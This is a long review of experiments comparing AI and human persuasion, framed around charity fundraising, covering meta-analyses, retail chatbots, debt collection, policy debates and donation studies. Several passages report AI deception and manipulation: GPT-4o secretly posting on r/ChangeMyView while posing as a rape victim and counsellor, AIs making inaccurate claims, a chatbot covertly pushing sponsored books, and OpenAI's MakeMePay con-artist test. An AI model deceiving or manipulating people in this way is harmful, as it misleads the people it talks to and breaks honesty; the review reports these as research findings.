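The study's donation results apply more directly to charities than its results on strategies, but they are weaker. The team compared all eight strategies mainly by petition signing. The only money decision in the second study was about 25p that participants could send to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither, which is closer to choosing a charity than to giving up one's own cash. Guilt, regret and pledges might work differently when refusing saves £20. For instance, anticipated regret could lead somebody to sign a petition even if they would resent the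 same tactic in a request for money. Petrova and colleagues' analysis of guilt in donation conversations does not rule this out.

The AI also hid its purpose, as the researchers had instructed. A chatbot on Save the Children's website can hardly do that, because visitors will assume it is there to ask them for something. They may be more guarded from the start, or they may not mind, because they came to the site out of concern for children. The study's participants had joined to earn about £12 an hour, and the petition opened as soon as the conversation ended. A charity will lose some willing supporters if they have to follow a link, find a bank card and fill in a form after the chat.

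Hackenburg and colleagues compared their AI's arguments for the petitions with a chat about something else, not with arguments made by people. An organisation whose volunteers already ring its members to ask for signatures therefore can't tell from the study whether the AI would get more signatures than they do.

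## Pooled studies, journalism and customer service

Researchers in other fields have often compared AI with people, and two teams have pooled the results. On average, AI and people perform about equally well. But one pooled analysis predates today's LLMs, and the other includes no experiment on giving. Experiments in shops and call centres measure real payments, although most of those customers get something for their money.

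### A pool from before today's LLMs

The claim that AI persuades as well as people in journalism and customer service usually comes from a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference between AI and people. AI was worse at changing what participants intended to do, but its effects on their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour did not differ significantly from those of human persuaders.

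It is odd that AI would weaken intentions but not behaviour, since people act on their intentions at least some of the time. Perhaps people say they would rather not deal with a machine and then deal with it anyway. But fewer experiments usually measure behaviour, so the average for behaviour may be too imprecise to show a deficit of the same size.

The results for behaviour also depended on whether the audience could reply. AI had a larger effect than people only in one-way communication. CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, suggests that people assume a machine is accurate and objective, and that this advantage disappears once they interact with it. In experiments on giving, however, AI's largest lead over people came in live chat with the Save the Children canvassers.

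One reason for the contrast is that Huang and Wang studied very different machines. According to CityU, their pool covered chatbots, smart speakers, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems, fact-checkers and AI doctors, many of which don't write arguments. Some experiments in this field also give everyone the same text and change only the supposed author. A tie in such an experiment shows that people don't mind hearing from a machine, but it doesn't test how well the machine writes.

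The paper appeared online in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers had to run and publish the experiments before Huang and Wang could collect them, so hardly any of the experiments can have used an LLM as capable as even the early ChatGPT. The pool is useful evidence on how people react to machines in general, but it is very little help in deciding whether a charity should let a current model write its appeals.

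### Seven studies of LLMs

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* is more relevant because it includes only direct comparisons between LLMs and people. Its search ended in May 2025, and it seems to be the most recent of its kind. Only seven of 112 papers met its criteria, providing 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants.

The average difference was 0.02 in favour of the LLMs (in Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size), with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. So any average advantage for either side is smaller than AI's 0.13 lead in the second Tilburg experiment.

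But the results vary a lot around the average. The meta-analysis reports an I² of 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between results is more than chance would produce. From this and the width of the interval, we can estimate that the true differences have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. In a new setting, AI could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 behind people to 0.25 ahead. The Tilburg result is well within that range, but the lead of about 0.34 over the canvassers is above it, perhaps because the meta-analysis covers older models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

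None of the seven studies asked anyone to give to charity. Of their twelve comparisons, six were about politics, four were about health, one involved propaganda and one involved a quiz. Ten measured attitudes or ratings of the message, and one measured intentions. Only the quiz comparison measured behaviour, but it tested whether people took the persuader's advice on quiz questions, which is very different from giving money.

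The meta-analysis suggests that LLMs may do worse where persuasion depends on empathy or an authentic story, because the human messages in these studies tended to be more vivid and the LLM messages more analytical. That would be a drawback for fundraisers using LLMs, but participants in the Save the Children experiment found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers.

The meta-analysis also found that the choice of model, the subject and the format made no significant difference to the results when tested one at a time. In a combined analysis, they explained 82% of the variation between studies, and LLMs appeared to do much better in conversations than in static messages, by 0.49.

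This result is too fragile to use. The statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results and, according to the meta-analysis, may be fitting noise. All the comparisons with Claude used conversations and all those with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used static messages, so only the two papers on GPT-4 could separate the effect of the format from that of the model. One was about politics and the other about health. The same analysis implies that the GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

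### Believing the news

The evidence from journalism is mostly about whether readers believe an article. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang pooled 30 experiments and found that readers considered news slightly less credible when it was attributed to a machine.

Credibility and persuasion are different outcomes, so a small loss of one need not mean a small loss of the other. News reporters usually want to inform people, so experiments on news seldom have an action to count. A reader can believe a report about an earthquake and send no money, or doubt some of the details and send £50. The claim that AI "persuades" as well as people in journalism therefore goes beyond what most of these experiments measured. The propaganda study in the LLM pool comes closer to persuasion, because it measured whether readers agreed with the message.

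An experiment on health messages shows that a more credible source is not always more persuasive. For *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) recruited 480 American smokers. Most read a ChatGPT message about lesser-known harms of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. The researchers told some of these readers that AI had created the campaign and others that experts and creative writers had. Readers found the experts more credible, but the label made no difference to their intentions to quit or to anything else the researchers measured.

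However, the messages didn't significantly increase intentions to quit compared with an essay on how tobacco plants grow. Because there was no significant effect for a label to weaken, this is poor evidence that charities can ignore a loss of credibility.

### A shop with nobody at the counter

Sales experiments measure what people do with their own money. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments that a large international online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. The most successful use of AI was a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything. It raised sales by 16.3%, but the comparison group received only an automatic notice that no customer service was available.

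The retailer also compared the chatbot with human agents, and tried AI in several kinds of marketing:

| Use of AI | Comparison | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Notice that no service was available | +16.3% |
| Chatbot | Human agents | +3.7% (not significant) |
| Chatbot, with human agents for unresolved questions | Human agents alone | +11.5% (marginally significant) |
| AI product descriptions added to any human ones | Existing descriptions alone | +2.1% |
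| AI-written messages to shoppers' phones | Staff-written messages | +1.6% (not significant) |
| AI-edited titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

The figures in Fang and colleagues' appendix imply that shoppers spent about $1.69 each when they got the notice, $1.89 when a person answered and $1.96 when the chatbot did. Human agents therefore raised sales by about 12%, so most of the chatbot's 16.3% increase came from shoppers getting any answer. The 95% interval for the difference in sales between the chatbot and human agents runs from about −6% to +14%, so the chatbot was at least nearly as good as the agents and may have been somewhat better.

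A charity that leaves questions on its website unanswered overnight could gain from a chatbot for the same reason, even if its staff would have answered just as well. That gain would not be evidence that the chatbot persuades better than the staff.

The chatbot increased sales by raising the share of shoppers who bought something, from about 6.0% with the notice to 7.3%. Buyers did not spend significantly more. In the Save the Children experiment, by contrast, larger gifts seem to have produced most of the AI's lead. A good appeal can affect the size of a gift more easily than the size of a purchase, because a donor can always give a little more, while a shopper who asks whether a lamp fits her sockets will buy one lamp or none.

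The messages to shoppers' phones are probably the nearest equivalent to a charity's mailing list. The retailer's staff wrote about 2,000 different messages, while the AI produced nearly 2.7 million. The AI's messages led slightly more people to buy, but the change in sales was not statistically significant, even though Fang and colleagues had data on 13.7 million people. So few of them bought anything that day (0.16%) that the 95% interval for sales ran from about −5% to +8%. Only about 40% of the people in the AI group received AI-written messages, which would also have diluted any effect. A charity whose emails get a similarly low response can't expect to detect a small difference between AI-written and human-written appeals from the amounts raised.

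The ad titles show how an AI can do worse than skilled professionals. When it edited a title for sunglasses, it removed "New Arrival", the sort of phrase that attracts shoppers on Google. Ads with the AI's titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues think this is partly because the retailer hadn't trained the model for advertising. Current models would probably do better, and so might an older one given a list of words that sell.

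AI has also done badly at presenting products in live video. UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans …yet* (2025) describes research in which human presenters sold significantly more than AI ones, which did only slightly better than no presenter. The AI presenters sold more when they looked and behaved more like people. This is another reason not to assume that an AI that persuades better than people in typed chat would also do so on video or in the street.

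### Choosing a book and giving up a dollar

AI can greatly affect which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 26.8% among people who talked to an AI that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the AI to promote the sponsored books.

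As in White and colleagues' experiment, the AI was redirecting a choice that people were going to make anyway. Everyone was getting a book, and a sponsored one cost nothing extra. The experiment shows that an AI sells better than a list, but most shop assistants could probably do that too, and there was no human bookseller to compare it with.

In the next step of the experiment, which is closer to giving, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Only 30% to 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the AI had produced real conviction, because people it had persuaded valued their books as much as anyone else did. It also means that the AI changed which book people picked without detectably changing whether they would give up a dollar for it. The AI had been told only to get people to choose the sponsored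 books, so it might have persuaded more of them to give up the dollar if it had tried.

Some of its methods wouldn't suit a charity either. It praised the sponsored books, wrote more about them and added caveats about the others. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where it was most lukewarm about the alternatives. But the AI chose its own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the lukewarm descriptions caused the choice. A charity that criticized other charities would look bad. It would also gain little from doing so on its own website, where the main alternative to giving is keeping the money.

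Warning people about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the share who chose one, which fell to 55.5%. This need not conflict with the large losses that charities suffer when they disclose their use of AI, because a "Sponsored" label tells people something different, that somebody has paid for a recommendation. Everyone in the chat groups already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they could still judge from the chatbot's description whether they wanted the book.

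Shoppers can also find out later whether the seller misled them. Fang and colleagues checked returns and customer ratings, and neither got worse when the retailer used AI. A donor receives no goods to send back, so if an AI exaggerates what £20 will do, the charity may never find out.

### Asking people to pay up

Debt collection resembles fundraising in that the caller wants money and has nothing new to offer in exchange. Borrowers have already spent the loan, and many feel a moral duty to repay it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI did much worse than people at collecting debts.

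The researchers used data from a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to human callers and others to an AI for the first few days. By the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had. Human callers then took over the AI's cases and closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after a month and barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments.

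On the first call that borrowers answered, those who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. They were also less likely to keep the promises they made, which runs against the suggestion by Shi and her co-authors that people make more empty promises to a human fundraiser than to a bot. Choi and colleagues think people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed in front of one. If so, an AI fundraiser would also put less social pressure on donors (the s(g) in DellaVigna's equation).

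A simpler explanation is that the AI handled the calls badly. The lender introduced it in 2018, and although it improved over time, it sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, it ended the conversation. Its calls were 31 seconds shorter than those made by people. A current LLM could do far better in all these respects, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain.

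Choi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Luo and co-authors on selling loan renewals. In that experiment, AI callers did as well as proficient human ones, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by saying they were AI. Choi and colleagues stress that the renewal was an attractive offer while repaying a debt is unpleasant, which would suggest that AI struggles most with requests like a charity's. But borrowers could tell at once from the debt collector's synthetic voice that it was a machine, and this may explain the difference instead. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to use the same AI for both requests and tell some people in each group that it is an AI.

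## Evidence from policy argument

Half of the comparisons in the meta-analysis of LLMs were about politics. In late 2022, AI-written messages changed opinions about as much as messages by ordinary Americans did. By 2026, in tests done since the meta-analysis, AI was beating champion debaters in typed conversations. The models had improved, but researchers had also moved from written messages to live chat, where an AI can produce several times as much text as a person. The extra text seems to account for much of the AI's lead.

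### A tie with lay writers

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models of the time, on 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of about 200 words and rated the policy again. In two of the three experiments, some people read a message by the AI and others read one by a lay writer. A third group read an AI message that somebody had picked as the best of five, and a control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. These are the changes in support compared with the control group:

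| Message | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| By the AI | +3.62 | +1.81 |
| By lay writers | +3.36 | +2.35 |
| By the AI, picked from five | +5.04 | +2.35 |

The study did not show that the AI persuaded better than people. The AI was 0.26 points ahead on smoking and 0.52 behind on guns, and neither gap was statistically significant. Pooling the two results puts the AI about 0.3 points behind, with a 95% interval from 1.3 behind to 0.7 ahead. The human messages moved opinion by only two or three points, so that interval still includes differences large enough to matter in practice. The third experiment covered four more policies, including a carbon tax, but had no human-written messages.

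Picking the best of five AI messages added about 0.9 points to their effect, a borderline result (p = 0.052). A charity could do the same by spending a few minutes reading five drafts.

Readers thought the AI's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, while the human messages seemed to use more vivid storytelling. The AI hardly ever wrote "I". A charity doesn't have to accept such a dry style from AI, so these differences don't necessarily make AI better suited to policy than to fundraising. Caffier and colleagues found that the AI's posts at Tilburg used more emotional and moral language than people's.

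### Political consultants and GPT-4

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants. The 4,955 American participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, saw short messages for or against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration.

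For some messages, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party. They called this "partisan role-play" and expected it to help because people tend to listen to those who seem like themselves. On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party did not significantly outperform messages in the other party's voice or messages without role-play. Poor imitation may explain this result, since readers correctly identified which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

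GPT-4 without role-play beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and by 2.4 when arguing against one. But it was significantly ahead only on right-leaning positions, such as the claim that elections are rigged. On left-leaning positions, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have struggled to argue for things they didn't believe.

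That is still a good result for GPT-4, but the consultants wrote only three messages for each position, so one weak message would make up a third of their work on it. The team points out that consultants often work in groups for weeks and may rarely write messages of this length.

Readers also quickly became more suspicious that AI had written what they read. Only about 5% of readers in Bai and colleagues' study thought an AI had written their message. A year later, more than 22% of readers in the consultant study thought so, but so did 25% of those who had read only human messages.

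Two other experiments tested debates rather than single messages. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Raters scored it higher than the human debaters for clarity and confidence, but not for convincingness or evidence.

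*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when it had personal data about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of pairs, excluding those in which the two were equally persuasive. If 40% of pairs had tied, for example, GPT-4 would have been ahead in 39% of all pairs and behind in 21%. The personal data may not explain GPT-4's advantage. In the much larger experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalisation added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

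### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

The first three studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* are the most demanding test so far. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a 100-point scale, had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chat, without telling them whether their partner was human. The AIs were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

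| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the people, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Lay people selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, one and a half times as much as the debaters and nearly three times as much as the random lay people.

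To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. These winners were about 50% more persuasive than random lay people. Some of that advantage may have come from practice and money rather than talent, because they had held about 13 conversations in the tournament and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which ten policies everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from the same firm as those who later raised money for Save the Children. They did slightly worse than the debaters, perhaps because they talk to strangers for a living rather than argue about policy.

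There is little sign that the averages hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The best individual estimate in the first two studies was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. The method behind that estimate pulls each person's result towards the group average, which makes exceptional people harder to detect. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

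Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have said at any point.

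After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. But their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which was not significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over people, measured within each study, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so even this small improvement could have come from practice.

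The researchers also restricted the length and speed of some AIs' replies. These AIs wrote about 55 words per reply, much like the debaters, and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. An unrestricted AI's usual 294-word reply would have taken more than eight minutes to write at the debaters' pace.

When the AI could use only as many words as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one. So the AI doesn't seem to have been better at wording its arguments, at least at that length.

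The test can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the constrained AI was limited in both. Length probably mattered more. Both versions of the AI sent between six and seven replies per conversation, so the delay didn't reduce the AI's chances to make a point, but the length limit cut its side of the conversation from about 1,900 words to 350. Waiting may also have bored people, who enjoyed talking to the constrained AI somewhat less.

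This helps explain why AI only tied with people in the earlier experiments. A person writing a 200-word message has time to look things up, and the AI's message is about the same length. In live chat, the person loses that time and the AI is free to write more. Part of the clear trajectory Tadepalli describes, from AI matching ordinary people to AI beating the best, therefore comes from the switch from short messages to live chat. For the same reason, a charity's letters may not benefit from AI as much as its live chat.

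The amount of information doesn't explain the AI's slight lead in the Tilburg posts, which were only 280 characters long.

### Do more facts persuade more people?

The researchers think the AI won by making more factual claims. They used software to extract every checkable claim and verify it on the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

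The researchers randomised whether participants talked to a person, an AI or a constrained AI, so the limits on length and speed caused the loss of persuasive power. But they didn't randomise the number of claims, so the 89% is only a correlation between group averages. Such correlations are usually much stronger than those across individual conversations, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways.

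Participants' ratings support the researchers' explanation. Participants rated the constrained AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, but the drop was only about half as large for enjoyment and feeling understood.

The tie between the constrained AI and the debaters is harder to explain. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five, far fewer than the constrained AI's 12. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the same proportional cut always led to the same loss, the debaters should have finished about 3.5 points behind the constrained AI. They finished level, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must also have persuaded people in some other way.

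*The Levers of Political Persuasion* provides better evidence that information matters because it randomly assigned the AI's strategy. An AI told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. An instruction changes more than the number of facts, so the experiment tests the strategy rather than the effect of facts alone.

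Claims apparently didn't have to be true to persuade. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

The *Levers* team told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The bigger danger is that a model told to produce more facts gets more of them wrong. When the team told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

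Stafford is optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*, arguing that if AI persuades with evidence and argument, it works the same way as a book or a well-informed friend, and that people will stop trusting it if it keeps getting things wrong. The first point is reassuring, but the second requires people to discover the errors, and a donor who hears that £5 vaccinates ten children will probably never check.

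### Persuasion outside the experiment

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) calls these lab experiments contrived and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world. Linch's best guess is that AI falls somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes things like building relationships and getting attention.

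Linch also gives an example of experiments underestimating AI. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and these arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Zurich researchers then secretly posted GPT-4o's comments on the forum, where it reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds.

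But the AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. These invented experiences may account for much of its persuasiveness. A charity can't make up experiences like these, however well they might work on donors.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the three policy studies rated the same positions again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9).

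The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but its effect may not have been more durable than the human one. If the human effect had shrunk in the same proportion as the AI's, about 1.1 points would have remained, which is well within the interval.

The small effect that remained counts against the idea that participants were only being polite, because somebody who moves a slider to please the researchers has little reason to give a similar answer ten months later. But most of the effect had gone, and much of the fading probably happens early. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

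Persuasion that fades is a much bigger problem for a political campaign than for a charity, because voters persuaded in January must stay persuaded until polling day. A charity can collect the donation before the effect wears off.

### How a policy argument differs from an appeal

People can tell a researcher that their agreement with a policy has risen from 40 to 53 without giving anything up, whereas donors have to give money. In the first of the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the AI that people said taught them the most also changed opinions the most (a correlation of 0.87), but they didn't get more signatures (a correlation of −0.15).

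Policies also have opponents, and AI had its largest advantage among them. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Some of them had to move only slightly, since going from 45 to 55 counts as a conversion. Still, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people fairly hostile to the position and 3.7 among those fairly friendly to it, although the friendly ones had less room to move.

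In 2022, the AI's written messages had instead worked slightly better on people who already leaned towards the policy. In a conversation, an AI can answer whatever objection an opponent raises, which may explain the change.

Save the Children has few such opponents. People who don't give to it rarely think that children should go hungry. They want to keep their money, prefer another cause, or doubt that their £10 will reach the children. An AI can answer that doubt with facts, but it has little to refute when someone wants to keep the money.

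Charity appeals have one advantage over policy arguments, because donors are less likely to hear a counterargument after the chat. Hardly anyone urges people not to give to a children's charity. Nobody argued the other side in the policy experiments, but Stafford points out that people who hear one case in a real campaign will probably hear the opposite one too.

Charity appeals may also have fewer facts to draw on. An argument about immigration or tax can use decades of disputed statistics, so an AI can easily find 37 claims to make. A small hostel may have only a dozen facts worth telling a donor, and an AI that tries to fill a long conversation may start inventing more. Even with the fact-checking donation chatbot described earlier, about one claim in eighteen lacked support. At that rate, a conversation with 37 claims would contain about two that the charity couldn't back up.

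## Why charitable giving has been tested less than politics

Researchers began comparing AI with human writers on political questions in 2022, but were slower to compare them on charity appeals. Worry about elections and disinformation probably explains more of the delay than cost does. Cost can't be the main reason, because the Tilburg team paid participants and writers less than $2,000 in total for two experiments with real donations. By 2024, AI companies were testing whether their models could persuade people to give money away, but they did so as part of their safety checks.

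### How large the gap was

Caffier and colleagues were nearly right when they wrote in April 2026 that no study had directly compared LLMs with people at prosocial persuasion. Xu's 2024 crowdfunding experiment had measured gifts after AI-written and human-written stories, and Biswas and colleagues had done the same in 2025 with ads for the WWF. But Xu was mainly studying the effects of disclosure, and Biswas and colleagues were studying how people use an AI writing tool. The Tilburg experiments were unusual because they were designed to test whether AI or people write better appeals.

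It is unclear whether Niu and colleagues' letter experiment came out before or after the Tilburg paper. Within a few months, the evidence grew from a couple of side results to include a contest with professional fundraising canvassers, which followed in June 2026.

The Persuasion for Good conversations, White and colleagues' experiment and the AI fundraisers described by Chicago Booth did not compare an AI's appeals with a person's, though they may look like earlier comparisons.

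Researchers still study political persuasion more than charitable giving. Even in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which includes the canvasser contest, about 85% of the 18,978 conversations came from the three studies of policy opinions, and the rest came from the one study of donations.

### What is still missing

Caffier and colleagues call for field studies, tests in other cultures and comparisons with professional fundraising copywriters. They also list as a limitation that participants gave away the researchers' money. Later experiments have done little to address these gaps. In the contest with canvassers, people again gave away money they had just received, and the canvassers were professionals at talking to strangers, not at writing letters. Biswas and colleagues included some copywriters, but chose them because their jobs involved writing, not because they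 knew about fundraising.

Caffier and colleagues suspect that AI's lead depends partly on how much English and American text its developers trained it on, and that the lead could shrink or reverse in languages with less text. In the WWF experiment, Spanish ads raised about as much as English ones, which is slightly reassuring. But there is plenty of Spanish text to train on, and the readers all lived in the US, so a charity that raises money in Swahili or Bengali can't learn much from this result.

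There is slightly more evidence on repeated giving. When the Save the Children participants made another donation decision four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% interval −2.2p to 5.0p). So at most about a third of the AI's original 14.7p lead probably remained. But making a second decision about £1 is very different from signing up for a monthly direct debit.

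The experiments also provide little evidence about donations of time or blood. Caffier and colleagues consider a small donation one of the less demanding kinds of prosocial behaviour, and long-term volunteering and serious personal sacrifice much more demanding. An AI that persuades someone to give ten cents may not be able to persuade her to volunteer at a food bank every week. The closest test so far is the clicking task in the petition study, where the AI increased clicks for the organisations by only 2.3 per person.

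### Fears about elections and disinformation

Early research on LLM persuasion concentrated on misinformation, according to Caffier and colleagues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes earlier experiments as mostly about public policy, with participants in the US and UK, and criticises them for measuring beliefs but not behaviour.

Stressing the gap helped justify both papers, because each filled part of it. But the gap also appears in the meta-analysis of LLM persuasion, where half of the 12 comparisons were about politics and none were about giving.

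Researchers outside AI also prefer to study harm. In *A research agenda for encouraging prosocial behaviour on social media*, Dörr, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) point out that there are many studies of hate speech and misinformation online, but far fewer of how platforms could encourage people to help each other. They count wider opportunities for philanthropy among the existing benefits of social media. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, by 31 researchers, notes that most research on digital tools meant to improve online behaviour has tried to reduce harm, though interest in directly encouraging good behaviour is growing.

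Funding may have followed the same fears, although this is an inference. One sign is that five of the eight people who wrote the paper on the canvasser contest list an affiliation with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with an obvious reason to study political influence. The paper's abstract ends with the implications for "political communication", although its final experiment raised money for children. The team used donations mainly to check whether AI's advantage extends from opinions to behaviour.

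Researchers may also have seen good uses of AI persuasion as less urgent to test. An election might suffer before anyone notices if nobody tests whether AI can mislead voters, whereas leaving charity appeals untested means some charities raise a bit less than they could have. This explanation is plausible, but no survey of researchers' motives supports it. Charities may also run their own comparisons without publishing the results, in which case more is known than the published research shows.

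### The cost of counting gifts

The Tilburg experiments show that a basic donation experiment can be cheap, so the cost of measuring gifts may not be why researchers study opinions instead. The team paid 1,432 readers $1 each, plus up to ten cents to keep or give away. It also paid 164 writers $1 each and awarded ten prizes of $10. The total was about $1,840, excluding Prolific's fees and the researchers' own time.

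The gifts were also a small part of the cost of the canvasser contest. The bonuses came to £2,888, while 1,020 ten-minute conversations at £140 an hour would cost about £23,800 in canvassers' pay. A team comparing skilled persuaders with an AI on tax policy would also have had to pay for the persuaders' time.

Researchers can reuse participants more easily when studying opinions than when studying donations. The 4,055 people in the paper's policy studies had about four conversations each, because someone who has discussed immigration can return to discuss another subject. The donation study used each person once. Asking the same people to give to the same charity again would have been awkward, since they might feel they had already given.

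The need for large samples better explains the lack of field trials. Suppose 7% of the people on a charity's mailing list give when a person writes the letter, the same share as gave to the hospital on Chicago doorsteps, and an AI's letter brings in 12% more donors, raising the rate to 7.84%. For the usual four in five chance of detecting the difference, the charity would have to send each letter to about 15,000 people. If only 1% normally give, it would need about 114,000 people per letter. Few charities have lists that long, and those that do may not want to experiment on their whole list.

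Charities may also be reluctant to share donor data or risk their reputations, though this can't be the whole explanation, because charities and universities have worked with researchers on fundraising experiments for years. The Salvation Army let economists tell its bell ringers when to speak, and an Ivy League university allowed an experiment on letters to 32,174 of its alumni. An AI trial carries an extra risk, since donors often give less when they learn that AI was involved. A fundraising director who would test two human-written letters might therefore refuse to test one written by AI.

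Gardiner, writing for a University of Pennsylvania research lab about the agenda by Dörr and his co-authors, says progress will need academics and industry to collaborate. That applies at least as much to research on charitable giving, because researchers can run a bonus experiment by themselves but need a charity's help to send letters to its donors. Lack of interest therefore probably explains why bonus experiments came so late, while sample size and access explain why trials with donors' own money are still missing.

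### One AI asks another for money

In MakeMePay, a test by OpenAI, two LLMs chat, one playing a con artist and the other a "mark" who has just received $100. The con artist tries to manipulate the mark into making a payment, while the mark has instructions to be rational about the money.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, reports tests in which each model had 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o, which played the target of a con. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model. But deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, collected the most money, 21% of what the targets had.

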